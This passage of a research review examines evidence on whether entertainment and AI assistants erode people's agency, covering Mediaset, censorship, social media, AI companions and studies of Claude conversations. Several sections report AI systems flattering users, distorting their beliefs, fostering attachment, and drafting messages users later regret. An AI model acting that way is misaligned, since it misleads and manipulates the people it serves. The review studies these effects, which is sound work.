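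Their opinions changed too. SCCEI reports that they trusted China's government 21.3 per cent less than students without access did, and were 64 per cent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. Chen and Yang found moderate changes in nearly all the knowledge, beliefs and plans they measured, with the median student moving from the 47th percentile to the 55th overall.

Both sides of the argument about passivity can cite this experiment. Pessimists can point out that almost none of the students who received only the software looked at the news their government was hiding, even though they were young, educated and able to read anything. But newsletters and at most $10 in prizes created a habit of reading it that lasted for about a year, until the study ended, so optimists can reply that the earlier lack of interest can't have been very strong. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated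 the value of foreign news because they had never read it.

The habit didn't spread far by itself. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. In a simple model of the student population that Chen and Yang built with this figure, censorship still keeps students ignorant if many more of them get the software, but not if all of them also get the encouragement. Somebody would therefore have to encourage them, but a government that wants a quiet public won't, and a company that earns money from viewing time has little reason to.

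Chen and Yang also can't tell whether entertainment caused the students' lack of interest, because their experiment varied access to news, not the amount of entertainment in students' lives.

### Italian towns that got Mediaset early

In the early 1980s, the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a national television network, later called Mediaset, out of local Italian stations. It showed almost no news. Light entertainment filled 63 per cent of its airtime and films another 27 per cent. The public broadcaster, RAI, gave 34 per cent of its airtime to news and 22 per cent to educational programmes. About half of Italians could receive Mediaset clearly in 1985, and almost all could by 1990. Berlusconi went into politics only at the end of 1993, so he is unlikely to have chosen the towns that received Mediaset first for their votes.

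*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compares later voting in nearby Italian towns that had stronger and weaker Mediaset signals in 1985. Two towns equally far from a transmitter could receive different signals because a ridge stood in front of only one of them, and the study treats such differences as if they were random. To isolate them, it calculates each town's signal in 1985 and adjusts for the signal the town would have received on flat ground, along with terrain, income and education. Signal strength had no clear relation to how these towns voted before Mediaset arrived.

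The table gives the effect, in percentage points, of a signal one standard deviation stronger.

| Election | Vote for Forza Italia, Berlusconi's party | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | +0.85 | +0.34 |
| 1996 | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| 2001 | +0.83 | +0.37 |
| 2006 | +0.95 | +0.26 |
| 2008 | +1.02 | +0.21 |
| 2013 | +0.20 | +0.51 |

The effect on Forza Italia is statistically significant in the first five elections and disappears in 2013. That year the same towns gave 0.52 points more to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with a quite different ideology. Durante and colleagues conclude that early viewers had become more receptive to populists in general.

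One point is small, but the early towns had only about three more years of Mediaset than the others. If the effect grows in proportion to years of exposure, a decade of Mediaset's entertainment gave Forza Italia about 1.5 points in 1994, though the three economists call that assumption non-trivial. They also estimate that, without entertainment television, Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer of the 463 seats that the two main coalitions contested that year, and 61 fewer seats in 1996.

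Turnout didn't fall in any of the six elections, so Mediaset didn't make people passive in the sense of not voting, though some of them voted differently.

The results for children are more worrying. Italians who were under 10 in 1985 and lived where the signal was stronger scored lower as adults in a 2012 test, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in numeracy and a fifth of one in literacy. In election surveys, people in the same age group who had lived with a stronger signal were 15 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and about 10 points less likely to belong to an association such as a union or a party. Only about 36 per cent of all respondents did either, so these effects are very large for a few extra years of game shows and films.

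These estimates are also imprecise. The estimated loss in numeracy is 17 points, against an average score of 253, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 points to 32. The literacy result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Italian army records, which cover 1.36 million men born between 1973 and 1978, give a more precise and apparently much smaller estimate. A stronger signal lowered conscripts' average score on an intelligence test by between 0.02 and 0.05, on a scale from 1 to 7. It also raised the share who scored too low to serve, which averaged 2.4 per cent, by between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. Most young men therefore lost almost nothing, and the damage fell mainly on those already near the bottom.

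Durante and colleagues found no significant loss of skill or civic interest among people who were 10 or older in 1985. Those aged 55 and over did move towards Berlusconi, apparently because the entertainment had attached them to Mediaset's channels. When the network introduced news programmes in 1991, they were about 17 percentage points more likely to rely on them, and the news favoured Berlusconi. A company with a popular AI feed could also use entertainment to build an audience and then influence its politics.

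The harm to children may depend on what a programme replaces. Durante and colleagues cite Gentzkow and Shapiro's finding that the arrival of television in 1950s America slightly raised children's test scores. Educational programmes can teach a child something, while a film at homework time replaces reading.

### Less able, or persuaded?

Angelucci and De Sio (2023) offer another explanation of the Italian results in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*. They argue that viewers adopted the values that Mediaset's programmes promoted. In data from a 2006 election survey, they found that early access to Mediaset had changed people's values, and that these effects were larger and more reliable than the effects on political attitudes in the original study.

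This would be a different kind of loss from the one Postman described. A viewer who absorbs her values from a television schedule can still vote, join a party and work hard for what she wants, but fewer of her aims are her own. The change would not show up in voter turnout or test scores. But people always get many of their values from the culture around them, so the objection must be that a few schedulers chose these values for millions of viewers at once.

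The two explanations could both be right. Durante and colleagues found that early viewers were no more conservative than others about abortion or same-sex couples, though they were more likely to say that immigrants take jobs. This is evidence against a general shift to the right, but it doesn't rule out changes in other values. Even so, a change in values doesn't obviously explain the lower test scores.

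### Television and distraction under one-party rule

Entertainment might also keep people quiet by making them more content. East Germany's communist government couldn't stop most of its citizens from watching West German television, but the signal didn't reach some areas, most famously the valley around Dresden. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used this gap in coverage as a natural experiment, drawing on formerly classified surveys of East Germans. They treated where people lived as chance variation in who could watch, because people who chose to watch might have differed politically from those who didn't.

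East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with life in their country and more supportive of its government than those who could not. Many researchers had expected free foreign television to undermine the regime. *Media Effects*, a research summary on Hainmueller's website, attributes the result to people using the broadcasts mainly for entertainment. Watching let them escape life in East Germany for an evening without leaving home.

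Of these studies, this one comes closest to Huxley's idea, because entertainment made people more accepting of a government that denied them a free vote. Yet the government collapsed in 1989, after most of its citizens had watched West German television for decades. Greater contentment may have delayed the revolution. Dresden may also have differed from the rest of the country in ways the surveys didn't record.

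Governments sometimes produce the distraction themselves. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, examined leaked emails from a local propaganda office, which contained more than 43,000 fabricated social media posts. The writers mostly praised the country, its history or the Communist Party, often in sudden bursts. They hardly ever argued with critics, although many observers had assumed that the government paid people to pose as ordinary citizens and argue for its policies online.

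The Harvard Gazette's *Behind China's viral curtain* reports the team's estimate of 448 million fabricated posts a year across China. King told the Gazette that the posts aim to draw attention away from topics connected with protest or other collective action. The study measures what officials did, so it doesn't show whether readers lost interest in protesting. The officials may have believed that distraction works, whether or not it does.

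AI would make the same tactic very cheap. At an assumed price of $1 per million words, a language model could write 448 million 40-word posts for about $18,000. A government could also afford to write a different post for each reader.

### Weeks without social media

If entertainment makes people passive, taking some of it away should make them more active. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020) tested this with more than 1,600 American Facebook users, paying a random group of them about $100 each to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections.

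The people who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent some of it with friends and family and some of it watching television alone. They became slightly happier and less politically polarised, but they knew less about the news, by about 0.19 standard deviations. The researchers detected no change in turnout. Some weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the others, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

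Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and their co-authors ran a much larger experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, paying some of them to stay off the platform for six weeks. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly because people participated less online. The effect on turnout was close to zero, and the sample was large enough to rule out a large effect. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on the main measure of knowledge, though it seemed to reduce people's knowledge of general news.

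These results don't fit well with a simple theory that entertainment distracts people from politics. Social media mixes entertainment with news and political argument, so people who give it up lose all three. Most don't spend the time they save on activism. The studies do support the narrower claim that people spend more time on these platforms than makes them happy.

Both experiments also leave the rest of society unchanged. A person who quits for a month still has friends who get their news and arrange their evenings online. If everyone quit, clubs and local newspapers might recover, and she would have more to do with her free hour, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't detect that.

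### Video games and young men's work

Agency also involves work. American men aged 21 to 30 worked about 12 per cent fewer hours in 2015 than in 2000, while men aged 31 to 55 worked about 8 per cent fewer. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, the economists Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst asked whether better video games could explain part of the difference.

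A man who loses his job has more time to play games, so Aguiar and his co-authors used time diaries to estimate how people divide extra free time among activities. For young men, gaming and other recreational computing was a "leisure luxury", meaning that it takes up a growing share of their free time as that time increases. But their gaming rose by more than the extra free time could explain. The economists attributed the excess to better games and calculated how much less young men would choose to work as a result of this improvement.

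The 2017 working paper "Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men" estimated that improvements in video games and other recreational computing since 2004 had reduced young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3 per cent. That would account for 38 to 79 per cent of the difference between the fall in their hours and the smaller fall in older men's. Surveys over the period also showed young men becoming happier, although fewer had jobs and more lived with their parents.

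Better games were not randomly assigned, so the result depends on the economists' model of how people use their time. If young men came to prefer gaming for some other reason, such as having friends who played, the model would count that as an improvement in the games. Even so, the estimate suggests that games so far have drawn some people away from work but are far from ending it. If each further improvement of the same size cut working hours by the same percentage, it would take between about 23 and 46 of them to halve the time young men spend at work.

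### AI-made music and video so far

The supply of AI-made entertainment has so far greatly exceeded demand. The music streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks made up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, coming for instance from software set up to play them for the royalties.

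Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which partly explains the small audience. Most new songs by people also attract very few listeners, because they compete with decades of recorded music. The figures show that flooding a service with content doesn't capture attention by itself, but they leave open what would happen if the service recommended the best AI-made songs to the people most likely to enjoy them.

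OpenAI tried something closer to that with Sora, an app with a feed of short videos, which it launched in September 2025. Downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025 and fell to about 1.1 million by February, according to data from the analytics company Appfigures cited in Ubergizmo (2026). OpenAI announced the app's closure in March 2026, and it has been unavailable since 26 April, according to a notice added to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

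Viewers' boredom was only one of the reasons OpenAI discontinued Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a great deal of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sora cost around $1 million a day. According to Ubergizmo, the app made $2.1 million in total from in-app purchases, enough to cover about two days of that cost.

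Estimates of Sora's audience vary widely. According to The Decoder, Sora grew to about a million users and soon fell to around half that. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026) reports 4.7 million monthly users in March, against 7.8 million for Kling, a Chinese rival. But people use Kling mainly to make videos, so its growth is poor evidence that they want to spend their free time watching AI videos. In October 2026, The Information reported on a plan to revive Sora, so OpenAI may not have abandoned it.

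Meta launched a similar feed, Vibes, in its Meta AI app in September 2025. Social Media Today reports that people generated three times as much content in the app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier, but warns that the launch inflated the figure because many people were trying a new feature. The figure also doesn't measure how long people watch, which is the concern about passivity.

AI has done much more to hold attention by choosing among videos that people made than by generating videos itself. Meta's *2026* (2026) credits improvements in the company's ranking software with a 7 per cent rise in views of Facebook's feed and video posts in the last quarter of 2025. PYMNTS's *Meta's AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag* reports that time spent on Facebook videos grew by more than 8 per cent worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, the biggest quarterly gain in four years.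 These figures come from Meta, which had good reason to impress investors.

An anecdote from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is consistent with this. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman got "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. TikTok's feed contained mostly human-made videos, whereas OpenAI's own feed, in which AI made everything, lost most of its momentum within months.

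### Longer exposure and stronger content

People chose whether to use Sora or Vibes, so the apps' download figures can't show how such feeds affect interest in politics or the ability to concentrate. An experiment could give some volunteers a personalised feed of AI-made videos and others an ordinary one, then compare their sleep, their knowledge of the news and how often they kept to their own plans. Running the experiment long enough to measure long-term effects would still be hard. The Italian children in Durante and colleagues' study took their numeracy tests 27 years after 1985, so a similar test of children who start watching AI-made feeds in 2026 would take place in 2053.

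Researchers studying the long-run effects of AI entertainment might have no non-users to compare users with. Italy had towns with and without Mediaset because mountains blocked its television signal, but a new app can reach every phone in a country on the same day. Researchers could still learn something if companies introduced a feature in one language or region before others, or shared the results of tests they already run on their users.

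The strength of the content is a harder problem. The older studies measure the effect of entertainment from their own time, and a superstimulus of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe would lie outside that range. If the effect grew steadily with the appeal of the content, researchers could extrapolate from television and games. But there might be a threshold. Most people stop watching a fairly good series when a friend calls, and they might do the same for a slightly better one, but ignore the call if the series were good enough. Every study of content below that threshold would then find a small average effect.

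Studies of television and games neither rule out such a threshold nor give evidence that one exists. They do suggest which groups to monitor most closely. In Italy, the loss of skills and civic interest appeared only among people who were children when Mediaset arrived, and the army test results suggest also monitoring people with the lowest scores. National averages for viewing time, turnout or happiness could hide a serious effect on these groups for many years.

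## Does using AI weaken initiative and judgement?

Danaher expects people to lose initiative by handing their thinking to AI assistants, as well as by spending their evenings on entertainment. The effect of assistants is easier to test than the effect of AI-made films, because people already use assistants for homework, office work and personal advice. Researchers can give an assistant to some volunteers and not to others, then compare how well both groups do without one.

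### An assistant that disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant for the first 12. The researchers had given it the problems and solutions in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right result at once. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, but wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

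They repeated the fractions experiment with 667 people, and ran a similar one in which 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university admissions test. The table shows how people did on the last three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control group | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
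| Fractions, repeat | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues tried to leave out people who couldn't do fractions by excluding anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26 per cent of the control group but only 3 per cent of the AI group, so the AI group kept the kind of weak participants who were removed from the control group.

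In the repeat experiment, everyone first attempted three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people based only on those results. They removed about 12 per cent of one group and 13 per cent of the other. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points but was still statistically significant. The gap in skipping was not significant and could easily be due to chance. In the reading experiment, both gaps were significant. The evidence that AI help lowers people's later performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them give up.

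The loss was mainly among people who had asked the assistant for answers. In the repeat experiment, 61 per cent of those with the assistant said they had mostly used it that way. This group later solved 65 per cent of the test problems and skipped 13 per cent. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group, and skipped 5 per cent.

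This doesn't prove that asking for answers made people do worse, because they chose how to use the assistant. The 37 people who said they had ignored it solved 89 per cent of the problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group, although neither group had used help. They were probably better at fractions or keener from the start. Such differences could also partly explain why people who asked for answers did poorly, even though all the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems.

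Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately after the assistant was removed. The control group had just practised on the earlier problems, while many people in the AI group had copied the answers, so some of the gap is due to missed practice, which another 15 minutes might make up for. Some people may also have been annoyed at losing their help, and in the fractions experiments everyone earned the same fee however many problems they solved. Liu and colleagues worry that each use of AI makes unaided work feel slower, which makes the next use more tempting. But they say they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours, or whether daily use would make it grow or fade.

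### Slower learning and lost skill

Learning less than one might have is different from losing a skill, and most experiments so far have tested learning. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 graduates puzzles that involved putting six objects in order from five clues. During a 20-minute practice period, some could give up a fraction of a point to see where one object belonged. The researchers then took this help away.

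The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose in all three groups, by 1.95 among those who had no help, 1.66 among those who could buy expensive help and 1.32 among those who could buy cheap help. The difference between cheap help and none was only weakly significant, and all three groups were equally accurate at the end. People who spent more of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help improved more. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for this, the number of requests made no clear difference to how much people improved.

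There is less evidence about people who were already skilled. *Brainrot* (2026) cites a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera, who became substantially worse at the task after continuous exposure to an AI aid. That study was observational, so other changes in their work may have contributed. Several surveys have found weaker critical thinking among heavy users of AI, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that such surveys don't establish a decline. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

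### AI that explains and AI that does the homework

In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Stanford SCALE's review of research on AI in education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 of the 1,686 papers they searched. They conclude that students seem to learn more by asking AI to explain unfamiliar topics than by having it do their assignments, though neither approach works reliably.

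*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises a trial in which Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of a chatbot with about 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Students with the ordinary version scored 48 per cent higher on maths practice, but 17 per cent lower in an exam without it, than students who had practised without AI. The other version gave hints and withheld the solutions. Students who used it scored 127 per cent higher on practice and did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

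Using AI can also help students do better when they later work without it. Contractor and Reyes asked 211 American undergraduates to study an unfamiliar technical subject, some with AI and some with traditional resources. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and most of the advantage remained a week later. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 people, participants practised responding to others with empathy while AI coached them by assessing their attempts. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

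Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which American college students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the correct answer with an explanation than from chatbots that began with encouragement and hints. This suggests that a good tutor doesn't always hold back the answer. The hints in the Turkish study drew on guidance from teachers, and the quality of that guidance may have mattered more than withholding the answer.

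Fan cites an Anthropic analysis of 574,740 student conversations with its assistant, Claude. In about 47 per cent, the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further discussion. Some of those students may have studied the result carefully afterwards. But after ChatGPT came out, students on one maths platform began to spend less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot, compared with problems based on graphs. They also did worse on the pasteable problems in supervised tests.

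Chan objects that Danaher never showed that most people would give in to the temptation to let AI think for them. A majority of Liu's participants did give in, though they had little reason not to. A student who wants to become an engineer has a much better reason to do her own algebra, and the Turkish trial suggests that a school could help her by choosing a different version of the same chatbot.

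Teachers can also delegate too much to AI. In another Turkish trial, secondary-school teachers who received an AI tool used it mainly to produce teaching materials and hardly revised them. Their students became less motivated, although nobody had told them about the AI, and test scores fell among students of the weaker teachers.

Nearly all of this evidence covers short periods. Barcaui gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a subject, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied conventionally. Studies that found AI improved learning have mostly tested students only three days to a week later. Most of the students in the newer trials were at university, so the trials are weaker evidence about children who start using AI before they have learned to study without it.

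### A month with an artificial friend

Companies can design a chatbot to be liked as well as to be useful. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some spoke to a neutral voice and some spoke to one the researchers had made more emotionally expressive.

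Few participants got hooked on the chatbot. The average participant used it for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum, and even those given the expressive voice averaged only 6.2, though the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. People who talked to it for longer ended the month lonelier, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But they chose how long to talk, so a bad month might have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot caused either change.

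In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal calculations of an open-weight AI model to make five versions, from cold and formal to extremely warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and expressed interest in a continuing relationship. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

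On a scale from 0 to 100, people at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was only 4 points. Yet people who talked to a warm version were about 6 points sadder when a conversation ended than those who talked to a cold one, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Of all participants, 23 per cent came to want their AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern.

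A month of using the AI had no measurable effect on people's health. Warm versions briefly improved their mood after a conversation, but at the end of the month, people who had used them were no more or less lonely, anxious or depressed than people who had used cold ones.

People in this trial got used to the warmth, and they liked the warmest version less than a moderately warm one. That counts against the idea that a company can make AI steadily harder to resist by adding more of whatever people enjoy. But Kirk and colleagues also found that people can stay attached to an AI after their enjoyment fades. Models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the level of warmth at which attachment peaked.

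AI that flatters people may make them less satisfied with the company of others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that agreed with them, a neutral one or one that challenged their views, and the rest used no AI. Those with the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with real-life company at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference is small, and the agreeable AI's users spent just as much time with other people. But by the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends or family.

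In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 55 per cent wanted to continue with the agreeable one. This group tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred to be challenged were more likely to praise the advice as objective.

### Two weeks without an assistant

Using an AI assistant may reduce contact between people even if the assistant is never presented as a friend. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They paid a randomly chosen group to stop using AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services.

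Compared with the control group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations during the trial and 0.16 two weeks after it ended, but their general well-being didn't change. They met more people and worked just as many hours. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT. The increase in social contact fits with *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study that links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people.

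The result from these trials that comes closest to measuring agency is in Zhao's follow-up survey. Two weeks after the trial, people who had gone without AI for a fortnight felt more autonomous and more competent than the control group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Neither difference had been significant when the trial ended. But keeping a difficult promise for two weeks might make anyone feel more capable, whatever they had given up. Also, 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the trial's final survey, against 74 per cent of the others. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but people who stay in a study can differ from those who leave in ways that surveys don't record.

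### Handing over personal decisions

Trials show what people do when researchers are watching. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment.

On one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Suppose a council plans to clear a forest. An AI assistant could mislead a resident into believing the land is only scrub, or press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she doesn't hold that view. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but be short of time and send the council a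 letter written by the assistant that misstates her position.

A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what she knows about her illness. A doctor could abuse that position, but a good one uses it to help the patient. Similarly, someone who asks Claude what to do about her marriage risks being misled, but she may still get sound advice.

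Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Claude might, for instance, confirm a user's belief that the government was plotting against her. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up around 40 per cent of all use.

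Signs of actual harm were rarer still. About 1 conversation in 2,100 contained evidence that someone had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 that someone had acted against their own values. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures may be too low, since few people who regret a decision go back to tell the chatbot. They are also imprecise, because Claude classified the conversations. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

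Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New versions of Claude had come out shortly before, but the increase was too gradual for that to be the whole explanation. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Claude may also have made fewer simple mistakes, so that fewer people sent ratings to complain about them and personal conversations made up more of the sample.

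### Why users' approval matters

Users gave a thumbs up to the flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general. AI companies use people's ratings to train their assistants. A developer collects judgements about which of two answers is better, trains a separate preference model to predict those judgements, and then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people like an assistant that takes their side and makes up their minds for them, this training will tend to produce more of that behaviour, even if nobody at the company wants it.

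The other trials suggest this could happen. Most of Ibrahim's participants preferred the agreeable AI, and Kirk's participants rated warm versions higher after one conversation than a month of use would justify. A company that relied on quick ratings would make the same mistake as one that judged a video by how long people watched it.

Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 situations in which an assistant might take over. For each, they generated up to 32 possible answers and used the model to pick the best. This didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. So this preference model wasn't making Claude more likely to give such answers, but it wasn't reducing them either. Developers also train assistants with methods that don't depend on users' ratings, such as using written principles.

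Ratings do reflect some harm, since people who had acted on Claude's words and regretted it gave a thumbs up less often than average. But people who had come to believe something false gave one more often than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. User feedback can therefore help a company fix advice that people regret, but not false beliefs that they are happy to hold. High approval may also have innocent causes, since a frightened person who asks what to do has good reason to be grateful for a clear, sensible answer.

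### Is a lost skill lost agency?

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill is disempowering only if a person needed it to perceive the world accurately, to judge what she values or to act on those values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, can still get where she wants to go if she has GPS.

The GPS example works because the traveller still chooses the destination. An AI assistant that decides whether a woman should leave her husband, and then writes the message telling him, makes the choice for her as well as carrying it out. She may also never learn that the advice was bad, whereas a traveller soon notices that GPS has sent her to the wrong town. The most important skills for people to keep are therefore those they need to choose their aims and to tell good advice from bad.

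Although a phone can work out fractions, just as it can replace navigating by the stars, Liu and colleagues argue that a child who doesn't master them can't go on to algebra, so losing a minor skill can close off more important ones. Persistence matters more widely, because people need it for almost anything difficult they choose to do. If further experiments confirmed that AI makes people give up sooner, that would be stronger evidence of lost agency than a fall in test scores.

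Keeping a skill also makes people less dependent on whoever controls the tool. A traveller with GPS relies on satellites that somebody else controls, but she could manage with a paper map. A person who can't write a difficult letter or plan her week without an AI assistant has to accept whatever price and conditions its owner sets.

Situational disempowerment does not cover this kind of dependence, because it concerns what happens to people, not what they can do. If an assistant made every decision as its user would wish, she would count as empowered even if she could no longer make any of them herself. Danaher compares agency to a muscle and would think she had lost hers. His view seems better for judging long-run effects, because her wishes will change and she will need some judgement of her own to notice when the assistant no longer follows them.

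### Measuring years of use

*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) reports that no study has followed the same people through several years of AI use while measuring their attention or their ability to write. Records of AI use can't fill this gap, because they contain the finished essay but not what the student could have written alone.

Fan sets out what researchers would need to know. Let K₀ be a person's ability without AI at the start and K₁ her ability without AI after a period of use. The change is

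ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

Researchers would also need a comparison group. Suppose two students both score 50 in September, and only one uses AI during the year. By June she scores 60 without it, and the other student scores 70. The AI user has lost no skill, but she has gained only half as much as she might have. An experienced doctor whose unaided score falls from 80 to 70 has lost skill, if similar doctors without AI stayed at 80.

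The later test should come some time after people last used AI and include unfamiliar problems, so that it measures more than short-term memory. Researchers would also have to find out how much of the thinking people did themselves, not just what kind of help they received, since a student can accept hints without effort or check every line of a complete answer.

Tests of skill would still not measure much of what Danaher fears. A study of initiative could record whether people carry out plans they made months earlier, how long they persist with hard tasks, and whether they reject an AI assistant's advice when it is wrong. Questionnaires like Zhao's would also be useful.

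Such a study would have to be large. A simple comparison of two groups would need roughly 1,570 people in each at the end to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the fall in loneliness in Zhao's trial. If half the participants dropped out over the years, the researchers would have to start with more than 6,000.

Few people would agree to live without AI for that long, and those who did would not be typical. Fan suggests letting everyone keep their assistant but randomly varying whether it supplies answers, hints or feedback on the user's attempt. With users' consent, researchers would then link their records to tests they take without AI.

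## Could capital replace labour and wealth gaps grow without limit?

People who keep their judgement and initiative will still struggle to move up if nobody pays for their work. Demand for their work depends on how completely machines can replace workers. How much richer the machines' owners then become than everyone else depends on what they do with their income. Economists have modelled both, and they disagree more about which assumptions will hold than about the arithmetic.

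### Hammers and hands

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless a war, a spendthrift heir or heavy taxation interrupts it. In his account, the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, so their share of capital keeps rising. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future with advanced AI.

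In the past, capital and labour needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated tools, each extra tool earned them less. The extra tools also let workers produce more per hour, so employers competing for them paid higher wages. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to people who control the few oases in a desert. Any one of them can earn more by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert becomes a swamp, water gets so cheap that together they earn less than at the start.

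The historical record mostly fits this account. The capital share in rich countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent, even though the amount of capital has grown enormously. Inventors have mainly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that businesses were short of workers rather than machines. Growth in the richest economies has also been roughly steady for centuries. If machines could already multiply without more workers, each advance in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate.

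Labour-replacing AI would end the shortage of workers. Robots could operate any extra machines, so owners could keep adding machines without driving down what each one earns, and the new machines would no longer push up wages. According to Trammell and Patel, this could happen without every job disappearing, as long as everything people make or do has a machine-made alternative that customers consider fairly close. They predict that labour's share of income will fall towards zero, though they accept that wages could end up very high in absolute terms.

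### Ten times as much capital

Economists often describe production with the equation
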